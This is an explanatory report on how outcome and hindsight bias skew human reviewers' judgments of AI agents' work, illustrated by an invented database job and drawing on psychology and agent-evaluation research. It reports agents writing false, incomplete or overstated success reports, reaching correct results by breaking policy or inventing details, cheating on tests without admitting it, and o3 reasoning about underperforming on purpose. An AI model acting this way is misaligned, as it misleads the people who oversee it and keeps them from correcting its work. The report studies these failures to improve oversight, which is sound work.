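# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging the work of AI agents

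## What a reviewer of agent work sees, and the two biases at issue

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a decision after learning how it turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher or lower because of its result, when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision's quality. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known result as having been more likely, or easier to foresee, than it seemed beforehand. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with people judging surgeons, gamblers and historical events. The same errors can arise when people review the work of AI agents, because the reviewer usually learns how the task ended before looking at how the agent did it.

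### Runs, logs and reports

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or filling in a web form. A run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the agent's final message. The log, which developers also call a transcript, trace or trajectory, is the step-by-step record of what the agent did and what came back. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, distinguishes the log from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

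The reviewer is the person who approves, rejects or supervises the agent's work. Some reviewers see a lot of information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the screen of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent works in a web browser. The screen shows the agent's plan, every action, and a summary of each group of actions, next to a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. A "Final Answer" appears at the end. Most of the twelve people who tried the system found the text and screenshots too long or repetitive, and most wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

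A log can also be wrong about what happened. One of the twelve had the agent order food, read in the log that three items were in the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two.

Most reviewers read the report, a short account of the run that the agent usually writes itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the report often becomes the main account of what happened because developers rarely follow each action. They compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the preceding logs and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or that the log did not support. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task.

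### Approval before and after

People approve agent work at two points. Sometimes the agent stops before an action and asks permission, or puts forward a plan and waits. The reviewer then has a proposal to judge and no result. At other times the agent has finished, and the reviewer receives the report along with the changed files or the completed order. Only this later approval exposes the reviewer to the outcome of the run under judgment. (Someone asked for permission may well remember that last week's runs went fine, but those were other runs.)

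Software is now taking over some of the approval that people gave before an agent acted. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default settings of Claude Code, its programming agent, for individual subscribers and teams. An automated check now examines each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous, whereas previously the agent would have asked the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission requests, many of them apparently by reflex, though they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Adobe and Nuro, two of the customers in the announcement, run agents this way and have their engineers review finished code changes. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people check the actions themselves.

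When people approve fewer of an agent's actions beforehand, they do more of their judging at the end, when they know the result. Developers already tended to work this way before the defaults changed. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents in the summer of 2025, twelve of them at one company. These developers set limits and drafted plans in advance, seldom watched a run in progress, and talked most about reviewing the output. Their reviews varied widely, from one developer who read and approved every line of code going into a larger system to others who treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip watching, so the pattern may not hold for jobs that run for hours.

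### An invented case

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a live customer database. Without a backup, the job has a 4% chance of failing and losing data. With a backup and a trial run, the chance is 1%. These precautions take a few minutes, and losing customer records would seriously harm the company, so a careful engineer would take them. The agent makes no backup. The job goes well, and the reviewer receives a report that reads "12,000 duplicates removed, all checks pass" and doesn't mention the missing backup.

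Reports usually open with the result because that is what the person who set the task wants to know. As one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "The only thing that matters is the end." Reports are also meant to save the reader from reading the log, so writers cut the steps first.

Everything in the database report is true, but the agent left something out. A check for false or unsupported claims, like the one Yang and colleagues made, would therefore find nothing wrong. To discover the omission, the reviewer has to open the log and notice that a line is missing.

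### The two biases in the database case

Suppose the reviewer does open the log, sees that the agent made no backup, and has the 4% risk estimate from the company's own engineers. The reviewer would have called the decision to go ahead careless while the job was still running. If the reviewer calls it acceptable once the job has finished safely, while still agreeing that the risk was 4%, the reviewer is showing outcome bias.

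Hindsight bias affects a reviewer's estimate of how likely data loss looked before the job began. A reviewer shows this bias if they now put the chance at 1% or 2% because the job went so smoothly that it seems never to have been in much danger. The error is about the odds, so a reviewer can make it without giving any opinion on the decision.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguished two ways that knowing a result can change a rating. It can change the rating directly, or it can change how probable the result seems to have been, which then changes the rating. To rule out the indirect effect, they told participants the odds, and ratings still followed results. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this finding with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Fischhoff had already identified the shift in judged probability in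 *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He called it "creeping determinism" and found that people were largely unaware of it in themselves.

In ordinary reviewing, both biases can act at once, because the reviewer isn't told that the risk was 4%. A good result can make the risk seem smaller, and it can also make the decision seem better at whatever risk the reviewer has in mind. Correcting one bias may not correct the other. If the company printed "4% chance of data loss" at the top of every report, the reviewer would be less likely to misremember the odds, but Baron and Hershey's subjects were told the odds and still favoured decisions that turned out well.

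Counting the result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept it when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not. Someone who knows only that a run ended badly may reasonably suspect a mistake, and a good ending is likewise some evidence of good work. People can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar jobs. Neither reason applies to the reviewer of the database job, who already knows that the backup was missing and how that affected the risk. The good result was likely with or without a backup. The reviewer should base the rating on "the stakes and the odds", a phrase that Baron and Hershey take from the psychologist Ward Edwards.

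### Sound and faulty work, good and bad results

Since a sound process can end badly and a faulty one can end well, there are four combinations. Decision analysts often draw them as a square, and the statistician Mark Otto, in Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), gives each corner a name, two of them with a flavour of the poker table. Filled in for the database job, the square looks like this:

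| | Nothing lost | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Backup and trial run** | Deserved win: 99 runs in 100 | Bad beat: 1 run in 100 |
| **No backup** | Dumb luck: 96 runs in 100 | Just deserts: 4 runs in 100 |

Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the bad decision is rewarded before anyone notices what was wrong with it, and people then repeat it. The bottom row supports this. Of every 100 runs made without a backup, a company that looked into its agents' methods only after something broke would examine 4 and accept the other 96 as good work. Organisations do tend to behave like this. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Otto advises giving good outcomes the same audit as bad ones.

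### Corrupt success and false success

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use "corrupt success" for something close to dumb luck, a run that reaches the correct final state by violating procedure. They studied simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Such an agent might skip an authorisation step, invent a confirmation, or tell the customer about a rule that does not exist, and still leave the database in the correct state. Most tests of agents check only the final state, so they would give such a run full marks.

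Their own scoring multiplies the usual success mark, 1 or 0, by six further marks, each also 1 or 0. Four concern integrity: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were accurate, whether it did what it told the customer it had done, and whether the data it passed on matched what its tools had returned. The other two concern service, and record whether the agent kept to what the customer wanted and whether it answered the customer's questions. A run counts as a success only if all seven marks are 1.

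Cao and colleagues also point out that even a complete log may not settle these questions. An ordinary log records which tools the agent called and with what inputs, but the reviewer must check it against the rules to find out whether the agent was allowed to make those calls.

This scoring depends on written rules or instructions, and Cao and colleagues concede that it misses breaches of the unwritten norms that experts follow. If nobody at the company wrote down "make a backup first", the database run could pass on all six marks. This report therefore uses a broader definition of corrupt success, which is a run that reaches the right result by a process that broke a rule or took an unjustified risk. The database run fits this definition because it raised the chance of failure from 1% to 4% to save a few minutes.

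In a false success, the result is wrong but the run looks successful or includes a report of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline customer who is told that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the airline's database has no record of one. Advani notes that no run can be both a false success and a corrupt success, because a corrupt success ends in the correct state. A run in which the agent fails and admits it is neither, and Advani calls this honest failure.

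The database job would have been a false success if, for example, 300 of the 12,000 deleted records had belonged to different customers who shared a name, and the checks had only counted rows. The report could have been identical in that case, and also if the agent had made a backup, done a trial run and deleted only true duplicates. A reviewer who sees only the report cannot tell these three runs apart.

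A reviewer who suspects a false success can check the database and find that 300 customers are missing. Checking the database won't reveal a corrupt success, however thorough the check, because the database is in perfect order. The evidence is in the log, and a reviewer who finds it must still count it against the agent, despite the clean database and 12,000 fewer duplicates.

A reviewer who mistakes a failure for a success has a fact wrong, which is not in itself outcome bias. The reviewer of the database job can have every fact right and still judge the agent too leniently because the job succeeded. So whether reviewers excuse the missing backup when they read that the job succeeded matters as much as whether they detect false successes.

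## How a known result changes the rating of a decision

Baron and Hershey, who coined the term "outcome bias", tested whether a good result excuses a bad decision. In five experiments with students in the 1980s, they described the same decision twice and changed only how it ended. The students were in much the same position as a reviewer who has read the log of the database job, knows the 4% figure, and then hears whether any records were lost.

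### The heart operation

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania each rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. Baron and Hershey chose 8% after a pilot test because it made the decision look difficult. The man's physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

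Subjects rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions stated the 8% risk, so hindsight bias can't easily explain the gap.

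The experiment contained seven such pairs, and on average the successful version scored 0.70 points higher. Subjects rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of comparisons, higher after a failure in 9%, and the same in the rest. The effect varied by case. In two pairs a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests, and the rating of that choice was more than a point lower if the later operation failed. In another pair a physician ordered a pointless test for a foot infection, and the rating was almost the same whether the infection cleared up (1.15) or not (1.20).

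Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, though they had rated successes higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the outcome, but their ratings favoured successes by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

### One result per person

Everyone in that experiment rated both versions of each case, which were spaced well apart in the questionnaire. Many subjects said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller. A person reviewing an agent's run sees only one outcome, so they have no earlier answer to repeat.

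When Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment, they used only the heart case and showed each of their 692 online participants a single version. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the death rate, the result and who had decided before they could rate the decision. The result had a large effect on their ratings. The difference between average ratings, divided by the typical spread of individual ratings (d), was 1.10 when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Psychologists conventionally call a d above 0.8 large.

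*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) also used the heart case, in a survey of 2,058 Americans who again read one version each. Oddly, the version in which the operation succeeded gave the risk of death as 8%, while the version in which the man died gave it as 2%. Participants therefore gave the higher rating to the operation with four times the risk. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04, close to the first set.

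| Heart operation, scale from −3 to 3 | Success | Failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician decides, first answer | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

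The gap in the last row probably understates the effect of the result. The failed version had a risk of only 2%, which made operating a better choice and should have raised that version's rating.

Aiyer and colleagues may have found bigger gaps because each participant saw only one version, and so had no reminder that the decision was the same in both. Someone who has already rated the successful version and then reads the fatal one can see that the decision hasn't changed and keep the same rating. Rating two endings side by side might therefore reduce the bias. But none of these researchers randomly assigned people to see one version or both, so the design may not explain the whole difference. Aiyer and colleagues also recruited from a different population and used a single case, and they point out that some other biases look larger when people see both versions.

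Their participants also differed from the original students on whether the outcome should count in judging the decision. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their average answer was above 4, and only 44 people chose 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), much as Baron and Hershey's seven students had done, but the group is so small that the size of the effect is uncertain.

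So outcome bias may not be mainly a lapse from people's own principles. Baron and Hershey's students had just worked through a series of matched cases, which made it fairly obvious what the question was about. Most of the online participants saw nothing wrong with counting the result, and those who read about a success thought it should count slightly more than those who read about a death did. A company can't assume that its reviewers already regard counting the result as a mistake.

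### Gambles and options not taken

Real medical decisions are rarely as simple as the ones in these cases, so a subject could suspect that the physician had seen something the description left out, such as how frail the patient looked. The subject could then reasonably treat the patient's death as evidence that the decision was bad.

Baron and Hershey's third experiment used gambles to rule out this possibility. They told 40 subjects that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event and that the person choosing knew nothing relevant beyond what was on the page. In one case, a man who visits some holiday cottages can have either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Across four such pairs, the average gap was 9.9 points.

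Some of the men in these cases took the safer option and then found out what the gamble would have paid, which also changed the ratings. Taking the $200 was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, even though the man got $200 either way. The average gap for the results of options not taken was 5.0 points, about half the gap for results that actually happened.

Suppose the agent in the database job makes a backup and does a trial run, and the job then goes smoothly. The reviewer now knows that the backup wasn't needed. If reviewers react as these students did, they will give the agent less credit for its precautions than they would have before the job finished, and may come to see them as a waste of time.

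### Judging the decision maker

People sometimes say "bad decision" when they only mean that something turned out badly, so subjects might have been answering a different question from the one the experimenters intended. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked all subjects whether the outcome should count, and used only the ratings of those who said it shouldn't. Subjects also had to predict the physician's future competence as a decision maker, from 0 (as incompetent as any physician in the country) to 100 (as competent as the best), and to imagine that patients would use the prediction to choose a doctor. The instructions explained that other hospital staff performed the operations, so a death couldn't reflect on the physician's surgical skill.

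Even so, the 25 subjects in this analysis rated physicians 3.4 points more competent on average after a success. The effect is modest, and the two ratings were equal in 62% of comparisons. But subjects who let results influence their ratings of the decision strongly tended to do the same when rating the person (a correlation of 0.85).

In the fifth experiment, Baron gave a questionnaire to 111 students in his own course on thinking and decision making. They had to imagine that another student chooses between two decks of cards, and that both of them win $20 if the next card is red. One deck has 26 red cards and 26 black. The other is a "mystery deck" whose mix of colours nobody knows. The other student draws once from each deck and either wins both times or loses both times, and each participant read about only one of these results. Before and after learning the result, participants stated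 whether they would let that person make two more choices for them, at prices ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5.

In one pair of conditions, the person who chose less well got the good result. Both people draw a card from the mystery deck and then switch to the ordinary deck. The winner's card is red, which is a sign that the mystery deck may contain more red than black and a reason to stay with it. The loser's card is black, so switching is the right move. The students nevertheless favoured the winner. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

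Few of the students seem to have noticed that the result influenced them. When asked directly what they thought of the other student as a decision maker, most answered "average", and many added that it was all luck. Only one of those who had shifted towards the result gave the result as a reason. A reviewer could write a fair assessment of an agent's decision and still be more willing to give that agent the next job after a good result. However, the students only imagined the game, and no money changed hands.

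### Experts, and people with money at stake

Results also influence the judgments of practising specialists. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where something had gone wrong under anaesthesia. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

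Those cases came from a long-running study of malpractice claims against anaesthetists. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, explains that the study relied on independent reviewers to judge whether care was substandard, and that the researchers wanted to know how far those reviewers could be trusted. Their experiment is closer to everyday reviewing than the card game is, because the reviewers were experts reading case records in their own field. It is a weaker test of outcome bias in the strict sense, because the records didn't state the odds of harm, so a severe injury could also have made the danger seem more obvious in hindsight. Every case had also gone badly to some degree, so the experiment doesn't show how the same experts would judge a success.

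Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested the bias with real money by having 266 students play a game in pairs, one as a kind of employer and the other as a worker. The employer won $6 if a die landed on a winning number, and started with one such number. The worker could buy up to four more for the employer at 50 cents each. The employer always saw how many the worker bought, and could then fine the worker up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar of the fine. Because the employer saw the purchases, the employer learned nothing more from the roll about how hard the worker had tried.

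Some employers knew the result of the roll when they set the fine. For a given number of purchases, they fined workers 67 cents less after a win than after a loss, a reduction of about a third. A worker would have had to increase their effort by 1.4 standard deviations to get the same reduction.

Other employers had to set the fine before they learned the result, which provides a comparison that the surgery experiments lack. In the heart case, everyone who rated the decision knew how it ended, so we can't tell whether a success raises the rating, a failure lowers it, or both. Brownback and Kuhn's fitted estimates put the expected fine for a worker who bought no extra numbers at about $2.10 when the employer didn't know the result. The fine was about the same after a known loss, at $1.99, but only $1.32 after a known win. For workers who had bought all four numbers, the expected fine was almost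 nothing when the employer didn't know the result and about 55 cents after a known loss. These figures are rough and compare different groups of students, but they suggest that knowing of a win reduces the fine for workers who made little effort, and knowing of a loss increases it for workers who did everything they could.

Knowing the result also seemed to distract employers from how much effort workers had made. Each extra number a worker bought reduced the fine by 57 cents when the employer didn't know the result, but by only 36 cents when the employer did, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Workers fined after making less than the maximum effort tended to buy more numbers in the next round, while those fined despite making the maximum effort tended to buy fewer.

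In another version of the game, employers could choose whether to look at the result before setting the fine. They already knew exactly what the worker had done, yet about 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost 25 cents. Workers were more aware that the result could affect the fine. When they controlled whether the employer saw the result before setting the fine, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay 25 cents to show a win. After the game, 70% of workers said they had revealed results because they expected good luck to reduce the fine.

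Brownback and Kuhn also found the bias in people with no stake in the games, so disappointment at losing $6 may not fully explain the employers' behaviour. They paid 99 people online to set fines for workers. These outsiders fined workers 26% less after a win, and they gave luck exactly as much weight relative to effort as the employers did. Bringing in a reviewer from another department may therefore not help much if the reviewer still learns the result first.

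Investment experiments show a similar pattern. In one, an adviser divides a client's 100 points between a safe option and a risky one, which has a one-in-three chance of a large gain and otherwise loses everything put into it. The client sees the split and decides how much to reward the adviser. Clients who decided before learning the result gave about 19 points on average, while those who knew the result gave about 29 after a lucky outcome and 11 after an unlucky one. Ratings of advisers still followed the results in a second experiment, which ruled out the possibility that clients were simply sharing their winnings.

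In a third experiment in the series, which is directly relevant to corrupt success, clients first told the adviser how much to invest. They were more satisfied with an adviser who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost. A reviewer who reacted this way would prefer an agent that skipped the backup against instructions and lost nothing over one that made the backup as instructed and hit the 1% chance of failure.

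### Why the result changes the rating

Baron and Hershey offer three explanations. One is that people judge decisions by their results, a rule of thumb that is often useful, even where it doesn't apply. They might learn the rule too rigidly by seeing others blamed for reasonable decisions that turned out badly. On this view, subjects in the heart case keep using the rule even though they are told the odds.

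Another explanation is that knowing the result changes which arguments people notice. When a patient dies during surgery, the risk of death stands out as a reason not to operate, and it still stands out when people try to imagine what they would have thought without knowing the result. In the database job, a clean finish would draw the reviewer's attention to the minutes the agent saved and away from the 4% chance of losing data.

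The second experiment tested this idea by asking 41 subjects to rate each decision and then rate how important the arguments for and against it were. If attention is the cause, subjects should rate the arguments in favour as more important after a success. They did so when a physician had chosen the operation. But when the patient had chosen it, or when the decision was whether to run a diagnostic test, the result left the importance ratings almost unchanged, although it still changed the ratings of the decisions. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy. In the third experiment, which used gambles, the result changed the importance ratings when the man had taken the risky option, but had no clear effect on them when he had turned it down. Attention seems to explain at most part of the change in how subjects rated decisions.

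People may also rate a decision by its outcome because they treat luck as a personal quality. Baron and Hershey did not test this directly, but one of their subjects wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Others credited the successful physician with intuition.

Brownback and Kuhn also tested whether luck affects how hardworking people think a worker is in general. They showed 100 people online a single round of the game, including how many numbers the worker bought and whether the employer won, and paid them for guessing how many numbers that worker bought on average over all 13 rounds. When workers had bought the same amount in the round shown, people guessed about 0.16 numbers higher if the employer had won, so they thought lucky workers were more hardworking. Brownback and Kuhn believe that this is an important cause of the bias, but the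 size of the effect suggests that it can't be the only one. Luck changed the guesses as much as a change in effort of a quarter of a standard deviation would, but it changed the fines as much as a change of 1.4 standard deviations would.

Aiyer and colleagues also found that participants who read that the operation succeeded were more inclined to think most people would have gone ahead with it. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the effect. A reviewer who knows the database job went well might similarly think that most engineers would have skipped the backup.

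### When the decision maker is an AI system

People may also give an AI system credit for results that it didn't produce. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched a series of buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first, then advised them whether to put on protective gear. Going in without gear was fatal if there was a threat, but putting it on took time. The robot's advice was scripted, so everyone working with the same version received the same advice, right or wrong, and their results depended on when they followed it.

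People who made more correct choices later rated the robot as more benevolent, agreeing more strongly with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Each additional correct choice went with a rating about a tenth of a point higher on a seven-point scale, after controlling for which version of the robot people had worked with and how often they had followed its advice. The number of correct choices predicted ratings of the robot's integrity in only one of the experiments, and the evidence that it predicted ratings of the robot's ability was weak.

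This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from surgery and gambles, because nobody assigned good and bad results at random. A person who understood the robot well might have made better choices and also liked it more, without either causing the other. In addition, people rated the robot's character rather than any particular decision it made.

Toubia and colleagues used a language model as the judge in the heart case. They gave it each participant's other survey answers and asked it to respond as that person would. The simulated participants all approved of the operation, and the result made no significant difference to their ratings. They were also far readier than the real participants to accept a risky vaccine, and Toubia and colleagues suspect that the model's answers reflect a general trust in doctors. If it rates nearly everything doctors do favorably, its ratings have little room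 to change with the result, so the lack of a difference would not show that it is free of outcome bias.

None of the experiments described here asked people to rate the same run by an AI agent with only the result changed. Such a test would not be hard to set up. Engineers could read the log of the database job, with the missing backup and the 4% estimate clearly marked. A third of them would learn that the job had gone well, a third that it had lost data, and a third nothing about the result. They would then rate the decision to go ahead without a backup and say whether they would let the agent do the next job unsupervised. Comparing the engineers who learned of the success with those who learned nothing would measure how much leniency comes from the success itself.

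A known result could affect ratings of AI agents less than ratings of human decision makers, if engineers are less inclined to think of software as lucky or gifted. The effect could also be larger in practice, because reviewers at work rarely have a risk estimate to refer to and are often the people who wanted the job done.

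## What a successful result shows about the process

Most of the people who rated the heart operation online thought that the result should count, and there is a reasonable case for their view. Reviewers rarely have time to read every log, and a company that uses an agent to remove duplicate records mainly wants the duplicates gone. Careful work ends well more often than careless work, so a good result is some evidence of care. The strength of that evidence depends on what the reviewer already knows and how often careless work fails.

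### What the agent knew and what the reviewer knows

Baron and Hershey sort information about a decision's possible results into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the judge knows when rating the decision, such as how it turned out. Joint information is what both knew. Judge information can't make a decision better or worse, because the decision maker didn't have it, but it can help the judge guess at the actor information.

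Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 experiment in which Mitchell and Kalb asked nurses to judge poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. Learning whether the patient had fallen changed how likely the nurses thought a fall had been. Baron and Hershey point out that this could have been sound reasoning rather than hindsight bias. The nurse on the ward would have known whether the patient was alert or slept badly, but the nurses reading the description did not. A fall suggests a restless patient, and leaving the rail down is a worse decision with a restless patient than with a calm one.

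A reviewer who reads only an agent's report is in a similar position. Once the reviewer has also read the log, most of what the agent knew is joint information. The log shows that the agent made no backup, so the reviewer learns nothing more about that from the result. The 4% risk estimate is joint information only if the agent had it. If the engineers worked it out afterwards, a fair reviewer would consider how risky the job looked from what the agent had read.

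An agent's reasons may stay hidden even when its steps are visible. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, examined the reasoning that models wrote as they worked. AISI found that models often took a step that broke the rules of a test without writing any reasoning about that step.

When the odds are uncertain, people can also learn about them from results, as they could from a red card with the mystery deck. If the 4% was only a guess, one job that goes well without a backup is hardly a reason to change it, but a long series of such jobs without a loss would be a good reason to lower it. If the true risk were 4%, a hundred such jobs would all go well less than 2% of the time.

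Baron and Hershey also see a case for punishing people more when the consequences are worse. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, serious harm is a clue to negligence, and a simple rule sets a clear precedent. By the same logic, whenever an agent loses customer data, a company could keep it off live systems until someone has read the log. The company could follow this rule without calling every decision that led to a loss a bad one.

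### The value of one success

Suppose the reviewer of the database job sees results but no logs. Some agents always skip the backup and others never do. From experience with similar agents, the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that this one always skips it. The job succeeds 96% of the time without a backup and 99% of the time with one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weighs each possibility by how likely it made the observed result. After one success, the chance that the agent habitually skips backups is

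(0.20 × 0.96) / (0.20 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.192 / 0.984 ≈ 0.195

The same method gives the other figures in this table:

| Results so far | Chance that the agent habitually skips backups |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 success | 19.5% |
| 20 successes | 12% |
| 1 failure | 50% |
| 1 failure and 45 successes | 20% |

One success barely changes the estimated chance that the agent skipped the backup, because success is nearly as likely without a backup as with one. An agent that never makes a backup still has a 44% chance of finishing twenty jobs without losing data. A failure is four times as likely without a backup, so one failure raises the estimate from 20% to 50%, and it takes about 45 successes to bring it back to 20%. A reviewer who can't see the process is therefore right to give a failure far more weight than a success, but would be wrong to conclude from one failure that the agent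 must have been careless, since there is still a 50% chance that it made the backup.

A success is stronger evidence of care when carelessness often causes failure. If skipping the backup led to data loss half the time, a single success would lower the 20% to about 11%, a slightly larger drop than twenty successes produce in the original case. Results are therefore good evidence about mistakes that usually affect the result, but poor evidence about whether an agent took precautions against rare disasters, such as making a backup.

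A company that runs the same agent very often could still learn a lot from results alone. Over 1,000 jobs, an agent that skipped every backup would lose data about 40 times, and one that never skipped would lose it about 10 times. The company would almost certainly notice the difference, but if its agent skipped backups, it would lose customer data about 40 times to learn what it could have read in the first log. Judging by results works better when failures do little harm, as when an agent drafts text that someone can easily redo. It also depends on the agent's habits staying the same. If the developer replaces the underlying model halfway through, the earlier successes are weaker evidence about the new one.

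### After reading the log

Suppose, slightly more realistically, that even careful agents skip the backup on one job in twenty. If a reviewer sees in the log of a single run that the backup is missing, the chance that this agent habitually skips it rises from 20% to 83%, a far bigger change than twenty results are likely to produce.

The reviewer then learns that the job went well. The chance should stay at 83%, because a job without a backup succeeds 96% of the time whichever kind of agent runs it. A reviewer who has not opened the log can reasonably count the success slightly in the agent's favour, but counting it again after reading the log is outcome bias. Likewise, if the log shows a backup and a trial run but the job still loses data, the loss is no reason to think the agent skipped a precaution.

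Some faults don't affect the result, so even a thousand successes would not reveal them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, in reply to the objection that outcomes are what ultimately matter. They describe an agent that considers deceiving its testers but then answers honestly, giving the same answers as an agent that never considered deception. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it wrote in its reasoning about deliberately underperforming on a test, then answered honestly. Kirgis and colleagues also argue that reading logs costs far less than running more tests, which is consistent with the database calculations.

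Their paper also gives a reason to be cautious about failures. They went through logs from the airline part of τ-bench, a widely used test in which agents serve simulated customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the test understate, by nearly half, how reliably agents could complete the same task five times out of five. The jump to 50% after one failure in the database case depends on the failure being real. A reported failure is weaker evidence if the check may be faulty.

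### When the report leaves steps out

Reviewers who can't or don't open the log also need to consider how the agent writes its reports. Suppose agents that make a backup mention it in 80% of their reports, and agents that skip it never claim to have made one. If a report doesn't mention a backup, the chance that the agent habitually skips backups rises from 20% to 56%. Learning that the job succeeded lowers it only to 55%, so the reviewer learns much more from the omission than from the success. If no agent ever mentions backups, the reviewer learns nothing from the omission, and the figures in the table apply.

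Some reported successes may also be failures. Suppose half of all data losses go unnoticed and are reported as successes. Twenty reported successes would then lower the 20% only to about 16%, compared with 12% for twenty actual successes. If agents reported every loss as a success, a report of success would be no evidence.

Baron and Hershey think that judging by outcomes is especially appropriate when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. For agents, this is a reason to check the database directly rather than trust the word "success" in a report. Asking the agent is not a reliable substitute, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. AISI asked models about their conduct after they had tried to break the rules of a test. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

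### How often successful runs have a faulty process

The 20% in the database example is invented, but researchers have measured how often real agents reach the right result in the wrong way. The most direct figures come from Cao and colleagues, who write their seven-mark scoring as

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is the usual success mark, the next four are the integrity marks, and the last two are the service marks. A single zero makes the product zero, so good conduct in one respect can't make up for a fault in another.

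They applied this to three models on the airline and shop tasks in τ-bench, with four attempts at each task.

| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | Runs that succeeded without a fault | Share of successes with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
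| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Someone choosing a model for the shop by results alone would have picked Mistral over Kimi, although Kimi completed more of the shop tasks without a fault. Repeated success was also weak evidence of a faultless process. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% without a fault on all four.

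Knowing that a run had succeeded would have given a reviewer some reason to think better of its process. GPT-5's failure rates on the six marks add up to 34%, so at most 34% of all its shop runs contained a fault. Among the successful runs, 27% still did.

These percentages count a misstated rule the same as a forbidden refund, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting faults by risk in future. GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions that the policy did not allow. It also tended to promise an action once the customer had agreed, then not carry it out. Mistral often invented flight details or got refund sums wrong.

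Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to find the faults, then read all 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt. They agreed with about 94% to 95% of its verdicts. This check shows that most of the reported faults were real, but not how many GPT-5 missed in runs it passed as clean.

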